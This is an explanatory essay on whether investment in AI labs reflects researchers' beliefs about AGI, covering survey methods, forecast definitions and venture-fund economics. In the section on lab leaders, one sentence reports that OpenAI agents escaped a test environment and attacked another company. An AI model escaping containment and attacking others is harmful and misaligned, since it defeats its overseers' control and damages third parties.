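# Investor expectations about AGI and the beliefs of AI researchers

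## What is being compared, and how can anyone know what an investor believes?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Some companies, including OpenAI, say they are building it. Venture investors, who buy shares in young private companies, have put very large sums into the attempt. AI researchers disagree about when AGI will come and whether today's methods will lead to it.

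Investors and AI researchers can look completely opposed. In January 2026, the venture firm Sequoia Capital published *2026*, an essay containing the sentence "AGI is here, now." Ten months earlier, AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, had published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling current approaches would produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power, data and training within existing methods.

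But the firm and the researchers were talking about different things. Sequoia Capital defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and acknowledged that this was an investor's working definition, not a technical one. The researchers were judging a method of reaching AGI, not predicting when it would arrive.

### Three separate questions

People often conflate when AGI will arrive, whether scaling will produce it, and whether AI companies will turn out to be worth more than their investors paid. A picture caption in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* contrasts the $56 billion of venture capital that the generative AI industry raised in 2024 with scientists' doubts that the technology will lead to AGI. The contrast makes sense only if the $56 billion was a bet on AGI. Some of it may have been, but the total would also include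 investment in a company that sells a transcription tool.

Someone can doubt that current methods will lead to AGI and still think it could arrive soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review largely drafted by language models and checked by staff at the research organisation RAND, cites the Turing Award laureate Yann LeCun. He holds that language models of the present kind cannot reach human-level intelligence, but in 2024 he thought that human-level AI might take only several years or a decade, with a real chance of much longer.

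The value of the companies is even less closely tied to AGI. Matt Murphy led the venture firm Menlo Ventures' investment in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Inc. Russia, which relays an Economic Times report, he argues that if frontier models improved 20–30% more slowly, the economics of the companies that make them would not change. The models can already write programs, handle documents and automate office routines, and he says a shortage of computing capacity is limiting sales. Revenue can grow as more people use the models, for more tasks and in longer chains of steps. Murphy does not deny that AGI is coming, and a slowdown of 20–30% is a mild test of his claim. He also has a financial reason for optimism, since Menlo's stake was worth about $14 billion on paper. But his argument does not depend on AGI, so an investor could accept it and buy the shares while believing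 that AGI is fifty years away and that language models are a dead end on the way to it.

The opposite combination is just as coherent. A person might expect scaling to deliver AGI by 2030 and still refuse to invest, because several companies will have it at once and undercut each other's prices, or because computing costs will use up the revenue. The second worry has some basis. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.96 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

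### What an AGI timeline is

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Forecasters often give a single year, usually the one by which they think AGI is 50% likely to exist, but a set of probabilities by date gives much more information. For example, suppose two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, each give the chance that AGI will exist by a certain year.

| | by 2030 | by 2036 | by 2045 | by 2060 | by 2100 |
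|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Ben | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Ana, if AGI must also do physical work | 2% | 10% | 28% | 50% | 70% |

Ana and Ben both answer 2045 when asked for a single year, so reporting only that year would hide how their beliefs differ. Ana gives AGI by 2036 three times the probability that Ben does, which matters a great deal to anyone who must return money to backers by then. She also sees a one-in-five chance that AGI will come after 2100 or never, which Ben almost rules out.

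The last row shows Ana again, with the same opinion of the technology but a stricter definition, which moves her even-odds year from 2045 to 2060. Real surveys contain larger gaps. One standard target is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for "full automation of labor". They attribute the 69-year gap partly to the definitions and partly to the effect of wording on respondents.

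OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it does not specify what counts as "most". The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score models on ten components of human cognition, and gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, 57%. By that standard, models were still well short of AGI when Sequoia announced that it had arrived.

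Forecasts also differ in what has to happen for them to count as fulfilled. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in products that many people use, and when it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector, but software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Researchers mostly forecast the capability, while investors depend on deployment because customers pay for what they can use.

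### How a venture fund works, and who else supplies the money

A venture capital fund is a pool of outside money, usually with a life of about ten years, that buys shares in young private companies. Most of the money comes from limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, who commit it for the life of the fund and let the partners of a venture firm choose the companies. The firm's partners charge a yearly fee and keep a share of any profit. They buy shares in the early years and sell them later, when a company lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it.

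Most of the profit comes from very few companies. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. Twelve fail and return nothing, seven each return the $5 million, and one returns 53 times the stake, or $265 million. The fund has turned $100 million into $300 million before fees. Without the one winner, it would have ended with $35 million.

Even that result is rare. Aram Verdiyan of Accolade Partners, which invests in venture funds, said in September 2026 on a podcast by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that only 20 of some 3,000 American venture firms had repeatedly tripled their backers' money, after fees, over two decades. 董, in *顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑*, a Chinese report of the conversation, adds that the average venture return over the past decade was between one and two times the money invested, which investors could not withdraw for ten years. Accolade earns its money by choosing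 among funds, so it has an interest in saying that good ones are rare.

Given this arithmetic, an outsider can't conclude from a purchase that the investor expects the company to succeed. A partner may buy shares in a company she expects to fail if success would pay enough. She also doesn't need AGI to arrive within the ten years, as long as she can find a buyer for the shares. Menlo first invested in Anthropic in 2023, when the company had neither a product nor revenue, and Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Once the limits on sales by early holders lapse, within a year at most, Menlo can sell at a profit even if the question of AGI is still unresolved.

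Venture funds are only one source of the money. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private placement with AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All six make chips or sell computing capacity, and Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A supplier may buy shares in such a customer to protect its own sales. Large technology companies also invest out of their own profits, with no ten-year deadline and no limited partners to repay.

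Sovereign funds, which invest a state's savings, can wait longer than venture funds and may want to attract an industry as well as earn returns. *The Reactor Is Not The Science Fiction. The Cap Table Is* (2026), a lawyer's article in The Legal 500, describes closings in which a venture fund, a sovereign fund and a large cloud company all sign on the first day. Its example is a nuclear fusion company, but it says that investment rounds in AI labs have also stopped looking like venture capital and now look more like the financing of a power plant. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic receive one third of the world's venture dollars. If that third consists of such mixed deals, the headline total for "venture capital" is a poor guide to what venture partners think.

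Some public shareholders have studied the company, while others hold funds that copy an index. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, and funds that track that index would then have to buy the shares whatever their managers thought of AGI.

### Stated and revealed belief

A stated belief is what a person says they expect, and a revealed belief is what their actions imply they expect. Economists tend to trust actions more, because people can easily say things they don't believe. But an action identifies a belief only when the observer knows what the person stood to gain from it. If an investor pays $10 million for shares in an AI lab, for example, an observer can't tell from the payment alone what she believes about AGI. She may think it is probable, or she may give it a 5% chance and expect a hundredfold return if it comes. She may also have no view on AGI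 and like the lab's sales figures, or expect to sell the shares to a more eager buyer next year.

Surveys avoid this difficulty by asking directly, but respondents lose nothing by being wrong, and answers shift with the wording and with who chooses to reply. Sarma and colleagues mention an old finding, from a small set of predictions, that forecasters tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were speaking in. Polls of investors also rarely ask about AGI. At the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, a gathering of founders and investors, 80% of those who answered a spot poll thought the AI industry was in a bubble, yet Newcomer, the publication that ran the event, found almost everyone optimistic about Anthropic's coming share sale. Neither result shows when respondents expect AGI, though the two can be consistent, because most expected the bubble to deflate the next year or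 later, and someone who believes that can be happy to own shares this year.

Public statements are more detailed than poll answers, but the speaker chooses the words and the audience. According to *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (Beliūnas, 2026), Pat Grady of Sequoia told Boston College's investment committee in September 2026 that AGI had arrived in November 2025. That matches what the firm had published in January, and the consistency is some sign of sincerity. But a venture firm has reason to sound confident to both audiences. The January essay addressed founders, whose companies Sequoia wants to invest in, and a college endowment is the kind of institution that invests in venture funds as a limited partner.

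Contracts are useful evidence of what investors believe because they bind the people who sign them. But they also provide for events that the parties consider remote, as a fire insurance policy does, and outsiders seldom see them in full. Even a very large commitment may not show whether the signer expects AGI. An earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which Reuters saw and Inc. Russia summarises, listed at least $518 billion of computing costs over roughly ten years, with about 80% payable whether or not the company used the capacity. A company would agree to that only if it expected enormous demand, but the demand could come from AGI or from a large number of office workers with subscriptions.

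Funding flows are the most commonly cited evidence of what investors believe. Sarma and colleagues treat the spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, which was planned to exceed $300 billion in 2025, as an implicit forecast. For comparison, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. They then give reasons for caution that weaken this evidence considerably. The companies that spend most are often those that make the boldest predictions, so their spending does not independently confirm those predictions. A company may also spend because it fears that a rival will reach AGI first, even if it thinks AGI is distant, and very large companies may have few better uses for their cash. One can add that funding flows count only buyers, so they leave out anyone who looks at a private AI company, thinks the AGI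 story absurd and declines to invest.

Market prices do better here because doubters in a public market can sell. But a share price mixes expectations about AGI with everything else that affects profits, and with the mood of the day. Anthropic offered its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 and stood near $95 by early afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), with no obvious news about AGI that day to explain the moves. Sam Grelck, an equity analyst at Truist, said beforehand that he would not view the listing "as a verdict on AI", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

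### Three meanings of consensus

Whether investment reflects a consensus can depend on what "consensus" means. It could mean what most people think, what the owners of most of the money think, or what most well-informed people think.

When wealth is uneven, the view held by most investors can differ from the view backed by most of the money. Suppose that 90 investors with $1 billion each doubt that AGI is near, and ten investors with $20 billion each are sure it is. Ninety percent of the investors are doubters, but the believers hold $200 billion of the $290 billion, or 69%. If everyone invests according to belief, investment flows will mostly reflect the believers' view.

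Counting only the views of well-informed people requires deciding who they are. Employees of the leading labs see unpublished results, but many own shares in their employer. University researchers have less at stake but see fewer of these results. In the AAAI survey, 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked in corporate research, so readers who think the companies know the most will discount it, while readers who worry about conflicts of interest will trust it more. Even the right group may not agree on an answer. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

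## When do AI researchers expect AGI?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the October 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports their combined forecast: a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

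HLMI is a demanding target because machines must beat human workers at every task, including physical ones. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. It also told them to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume no major disruption to scientific work.

Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability that HLMI would exist by then. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average probability reaches 50% in 2047. This may differ from the year by which half of researchers think HLMI is more likely than not. Individual curves varied very widely. The margin of error around the average was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because more people answered, not because their views had converged.

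### Why the same survey gives 2047 and 2116

The even-odds date of 2116 is for the full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. It is odd that this date is so much later than the one for HLMI. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably carry out every occupation, or very nearly, and the two dates should be close together.

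They have been far apart in every round. The first three rows of the table come from Grace and colleagues, and the last comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the December 2024 survey.

| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance by | Full automation of labour, 50% chance by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
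| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume uninterrupted scientific work. The question about full automation came at the end of a series in which respondents first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents who have just considered surgeons and the job they think is hardest to automate are probably less inclined to expect full automation soon.

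Whether the survey asked for years or probabilities also changed the HLMI date by 17 years, though this ought to matter even less. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. It gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability of HLMI within each. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, or by about 2040, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years, or by about 2057. The published figure of 2047 combines the two.

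The distant dates also seem only loosely connected to respondents' views about the near future. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates of 32 specific milestones, such as building a payment website from scratch or folding laundry, moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Over the same period, the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Changes this large are hard to explain by the small shift in the milestones. More likely, respondents changed their general impression of how fast the field was moving, in a year that included the launch of ChatGPT.

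If the two questions measure the same thing, their answers can be pooled. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* describes a reanalysis that pools the 2023 answers and gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The reanalysis also takes the median of individual forecasts instead of the mean, so part of the difference from the earlier results comes from how the forecasts were combined. The earlier method gave an 80% date for full automation of 2843, which is unlikely to be anyone's considered opinion.

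So 2047, 2073 and 2116 are all defensible readings of what the same people believed in the same month. According to the reanalysis, people quote the HLMI date much more often than the occupations date, so the public impression of what researchers think is based on the earliest of the three. The choice matters a lot to a venture fund that raised its money in 2023 and has to return it by about 2033. In the usual reading, researchers gave HLMI a 20% chance by 2031. In the pooled version, the chance doesn't reach 20% until 15 years after the fund has to return its money.

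### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing answers from people it had invited by mistake. The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving had moved to 2042.

Respondents placed HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away eight years later. The forecast date moved by only about a year between 2016 and 2022, so nearly all of its change came after 2022. The expected wait shrank by more than the date moved, because time also passed between surveys. It fell from 24 years to 18 in the 14 months between the last two surveys.

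As Portfolio points out, the answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. They predate every AI model released in 2025 and 2026. The survey series isn't enough to conclude that the same researchers would give an earlier date now, because the expected date for full automation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 before it started to move earlier.

A much more recent but small poll by the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report. The poll defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. By that definition, 22.3% said AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to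 five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible.

About two thirds of this group thought AGI was either already here or at most five years away. This result can't be compared with the 2042 estimate because the questions are too different. A machine that matches one well-trained person at intellectual work is far less capable than one that beats everybody at everything and costs less. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the poll also accepted people who had contributed only to papers that had not been peer reviewed.

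### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A better recent source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which gives results from a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so it is broader than a panel of AI researchers. The institute also asks the same questions of members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events of all kinds. The AGI forecasts date from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

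The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that passes two tests:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard of comparison is human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

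A footnote to the same post describes the target as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Asked to suppose that this would happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80% for the first question, but their median date for a 50% chance was 2047.

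The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. They put the chance of that at 80%, and the chance of arrival by 2050 in that case at 50%, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the overall chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. For superforecasters, the overall chance is about 40% by 2047.

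These products are approximate because the median of a set of products isn't generally the product of the medians. For example, three invented panellists might give AGI a 30%, 80% and 99% chance of arriving this century, and a 10%, 50% and 95% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives this century at all. The two medians are 80% and 50%, as in the real panel. If the panellists gave both sets of answers in the same order, their overall chances for 2050 would be 3%, 40% and 94%, with a median of 40%. But if their second answers were 95%, 10% and 50% respectively, the overall chances would be 28.5%, 8% and 49.5%, with a median of 28.5%. Calculating the true figure would require the individual answers, but it is probably fairly close to 40%, because people who are confident that AGI will come probably also tend to expect it sooner.

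The panel's date is later than the AI Impacts date of 2042, even though the panel answered more than a year afterwards. Most of the differences in definition should make the panel's date earlier. The institute's AGI needn't do physical work, may fail on a tenth of the tasks in each job, and may cost more than a person. But it must be on sale, and a majority of the panel must agree that it qualifies, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible. Those two conditions could add some years, but they seem unlikely to account for the whole difference. The respondents were also different, and the institute asked separately whether AGI would arrive this century at all, which may have made the panel take the possibility that it won't more seriously.

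The panel's date for AGI was late, but many panellists evidently expect enormous effects from systems that would fail the institute's test. The institute asked them to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the level of the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35% chance of something at least as important as agriculture by 2040, compared with roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose, because the first figure adds averages and the second multiplies medians.

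They also expected steady progress in the near term. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled human. The median expert expected a model to complete tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The experts therefore expected a gap of decades between a machine that can usually do a day's programming and one that can do nearly all office work. Someone who thinks the first would quickly lead to the second could accept their forecast for 2030 but would reject their AGI date.

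The medians don't show how much the experts disagree. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 round of the panel, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard mathematical problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only a 30% chance.

### A dispute about what the panel predicted

Critics have objected to how the institute worded and reported one of its earlier questions. It asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely resembled a "rapid" progress scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress.

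The probability of rapid progress is easy to confuse with the share of panellists expected to see progress as rapid, but a panellist could answer 23% for very different reasons. She might think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everybody on the panel will recognise it, and that otherwise nobody will see progress as rapid. Or she might be certain that progress will be middling and expect 23% of her colleagues to see it as rapid anyway, in which case she gives rapid progress no chance.

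The discussion took place under the Forecasting Research Institute's online forum post *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, where one commenter credited much of the criticism to a writer called titotal. The institute reworded the post and its report in response. Both now describe the 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

The 2026 AGI question has a milder form of the same problem. The 80% is a real probability because it concerns a single event, but that event is a majority verdict by the panel. Panellists might disagree for years about whether a system is AGI, so someone who expects AGI in 2040 could sensibly give a later date for the verdict. The institute states the wording in the body of its post, under a heading that says most experts expect "AGI" before 2100.

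### University researchers, company researchers and lab leaders

If researchers in AI companies expected AGI much sooner than those in universities, it would help explain why investors who listen to the companies are so optimistic. The large surveys are a poor guide to whether they do. AI Impacts draws its sample from people who publish at certain conferences, and the leading companies have been publishing less and less there. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' researchers think staff of these companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 results.

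AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methods of its 2023 survey compares researchers in industry and academia on the danger of AI. Both groups gave a median probability of at least 5% for human extinction or a comparable disaster. Substantial worry is therefore common to both, but this doesn't show whether they differ on dates. Grace and colleagues highlight a geographical difference in HLMI dates. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. The Forecasting Research Institute gives one AGI date for all its experts together.

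Interviews provide more direct evidence. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. They worked at companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at universities such as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Most expected AI systems to improve at programming and mathematics and eventually to develop AI themselves, and 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about whether AI would then improve itself at an explosive rate, with university researchers more sceptical than those at companies.

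Anyone who expects such a feedback loop has a reason to expect AGI soon after it begins. But people can doubt an explosion without expecting AGI later, and the interviewees disagreed about timelines in general. The interviews can show what sort of disagreement exists, but 25 people, split between two kinds of employer, are too few to measure the size of any difference. A larger survey would be needed to find out how many people hold each view.

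Portfolio says that the median expert on the LEAP panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. A belief that AGI is close helps these executives raise money and recruit staff, but they may still be sincere. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found or join a company that is trying to build it, so optimists would be in charge of these companies even if nobody exaggerated.

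Their recent statements don't all serve their obvious commercial interest. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. This shouldn't be read as a forecast of when AGI will arrive, because existing systems already gave plenty of cause for worry. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

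Employees of AI labs face the same doubts about their motives as their bosses. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly about human extinction. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious because a lab pays her. According to SMARTmania, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Interviews like these can't make up for the absence of company researchers from the surveys.

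### Who answers and who does not

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2023 survey, and about 10% took part in 2024. AI Impacts argues that this is normal for a survey sent to so many people, and mentions another large survey of AI researchers that got 4%. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't, so the group has tried to keep opinions from affecting who takes part. It pays respondents, sends reminders, and describes the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit out of disapproval.

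There is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce the headline risk figure, despite a common suspicion that people who worry about AI are more likely to respond. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers probably respond more often, but only about 10% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Those who had thought little or not at all about this gave the same median probability of extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as the whole sample. This is weaker evidence about timelines, because people who agree about the danger can disagree about the date.

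AI Impacts found two notable differences between respondents and non-respondents on the characteristics it could compare. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, though they were only around a tenth of those invited. People with a first degree from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. Because this group expects HLMI sooner, a perfectly representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. Including more staff from the leading companies might move the date earlier still, if the division that Field and colleagues found extends to timelines.

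There may also be a bias in the other direction. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Better sampling can't remove this bias, because people who decided years ago that AI had little potential have probably left the field. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that expertise in building AI systems doesn't make researchers experts in forecasting.

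## Do researchers think that scaling leads to AGI?

A researcher who expects HLMI by 2042 may think that larger versions of today's models will be enough, or may be counting on an idea that nobody has had yet. AAAI asked its members whether scaling would be enough and published their answers in a March 2025 report. Journalists have often cited those answers as evidence that researchers doubt the AI companies' plans.

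### The AAAI survey

AAAI asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey as a whole had 475 respondents. About two thirds were academics, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

The 76% may be a share of only some of the 475 respondents, though news reports usually treat it as a share of them all. The survey covered 17 topics, and respondents could choose which ones to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If as many people answered the AGI questions as the reasoning questions, the 76% would be about 200 researchers. AAAI warns that people who chose the robotics topic may not be typical, and the same could be true of those who chose AGI.

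The survey also asked about research priorities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites its finding that 77% preferred designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to pursuing AGI directly, while 23% preferred the reverse. This tells us little about how many want AGI, since hardly anyone would argue for an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit. Other answers are more informative. The Decoder reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, and that 82% wanted the public to control any AGI that private companies developed. Most of these researchers evidently thought AGI was worth planning for, even if they doubted that scaling would lead to it.

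On the public image of AI, 79% said that perceptions of its capabilities did not match reality. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* adds that 90% thought the mismatch was hindering research, and that 74% of those thought hype was driving the direction of research. Rodney Brooks, the MIT computer scientist who led the report's chapter on the topic, thinks the public expects too much. But Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia, who led another chapter, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions lag the technology by a year or two.

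### What the 76% leaves open

The scaling question includes neither a date nor numerical probabilities. "Unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 40% chance, a difference that would matter to investors. O'Donovan and colleagues object to using surveys to collect researchers' forecasts because the results hide how uncertain and varied the researchers' views are. They think better of the AAAI survey, in which scientists reflected on their own field, but its scaling question also requires a forecast.

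Journalists then reported the question as if it were about language models rather than current AI approaches in general. The Decoder's headline was about language models, and Live Science reported that respondents had judged "the scaling up of large language models". Fortune (2025) cited the result alongside Yann LeCun's remark that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models, and concluded that most academics seemed to agree with him. That much is fair, because if scaling all current approaches won't produce AGI, scaling language models alone won't either.

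But the wider wording doesn't support the idea that researchers already have a better method, or Live Science's headline, which called current models a "dead end". A respondent could think that language models will be a large part of the first AGI and still doubt that making them bigger is enough.

Many respondents said what they thought was missing. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority doubted that neural networks alone could match human intelligence. Most wanted a lot of symbolic AI, the older kind of program that applies explicit rules to explicit facts. AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% said at least half. The other 38.2% said a quarter or less, though The Decoder calls the result a strong consensus. The question was part of the reasoning topic, and 79%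 of the people who chose that topic said it was relevant to their research. Research on reasoning has traditionally used symbolic AI, so some of them were probably recommending their own speciality.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

Doubts about scaling predate ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots, in May and June 2022. Its analysis covers 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Most (73%) were academics, as in the AAAI survey.

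The survey asked respondents whether scaling up established techniques, using whatever computing power and data could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed, but on average respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would. This was the largest gap between actual and predicted opinion in the survey.

Researchers can misjudge what others in their field believe. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of the latest large models didn't reflect what most researchers thought. A researcher who doubts scaling but hears enthusiasm for it at every conference may conclude that half of her colleagues are convinced and keep quiet about her doubts. Her silence then makes the enthusiasts look even more numerous to everyone else. An outsider who judged the field by its public debate would also overestimate how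 many researchers believe in scaling.

Part of the gap may come from the sample. Respondents guessed the views of all active authors in the field, but Michael and colleagues compared the guesses with the views of those who answered the survey, 37% of whom had heard about it on Twitter. If supporters of scaling were less likely to take part, true support was above 17%, though it would have to be about 47% to close the 30-point gap.

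Although 72% of the same respondents said the field focused too much on scale, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI, with each respondent using their own definition of the term. In 2022, many researchers thought that scaling helps but not that it is sufficient. The 17% can't be compared directly with the 24% or less who did not answer "unlikely" in the AAAI survey, because the first question was about solving every problem in language processing and the second was about building AGI.

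### Why scaling might not be enough

Language models learn by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, and LeCun thinks this is the wrong kind of experience. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, a Vietnamese report, gives his arithmetic. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of roughly three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes of visual information a second, or roughly 115 terabytes in total. The child has seen at least as much data as the model has read, and has learned from it how objects move and what happens when you push them.

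The comparison shows that text isn't the only large source of data, but not that vision is necessary for intelligence, since people born blind reason perfectly well. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the number of bytes overstates how much there is to learn.

LeCun also points to what machines still can't do. In October 2026 he said that no robot could do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that fully self-driving cars did not exist although a teenager learns to drive in hours, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He wants "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions, and he left Meta to build them at his company, AMI Labs, as Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) describes. His examples are strong evidence if AGI has to do physical work, but weaker if it only has to do intellectual work.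 He accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who helped to organise the AAAI report, has a more technical objection. He told Live Science that current methods train large "feedforward circuits", in which information passes once from input to output. Such a circuit can't repeat a step as many times as a problem requires, so it needs an enormous number of components to represent some quite simple concepts, and even then only approximates them. The result is something like a giant lookup table with gaps. Russell's example is that ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs by finding the gaps. The objection is weaker against models that write out their reasoning, because they feed each step back in as input to the next and so can repeat an operation many times. Each step still has the limits that Russell describes.

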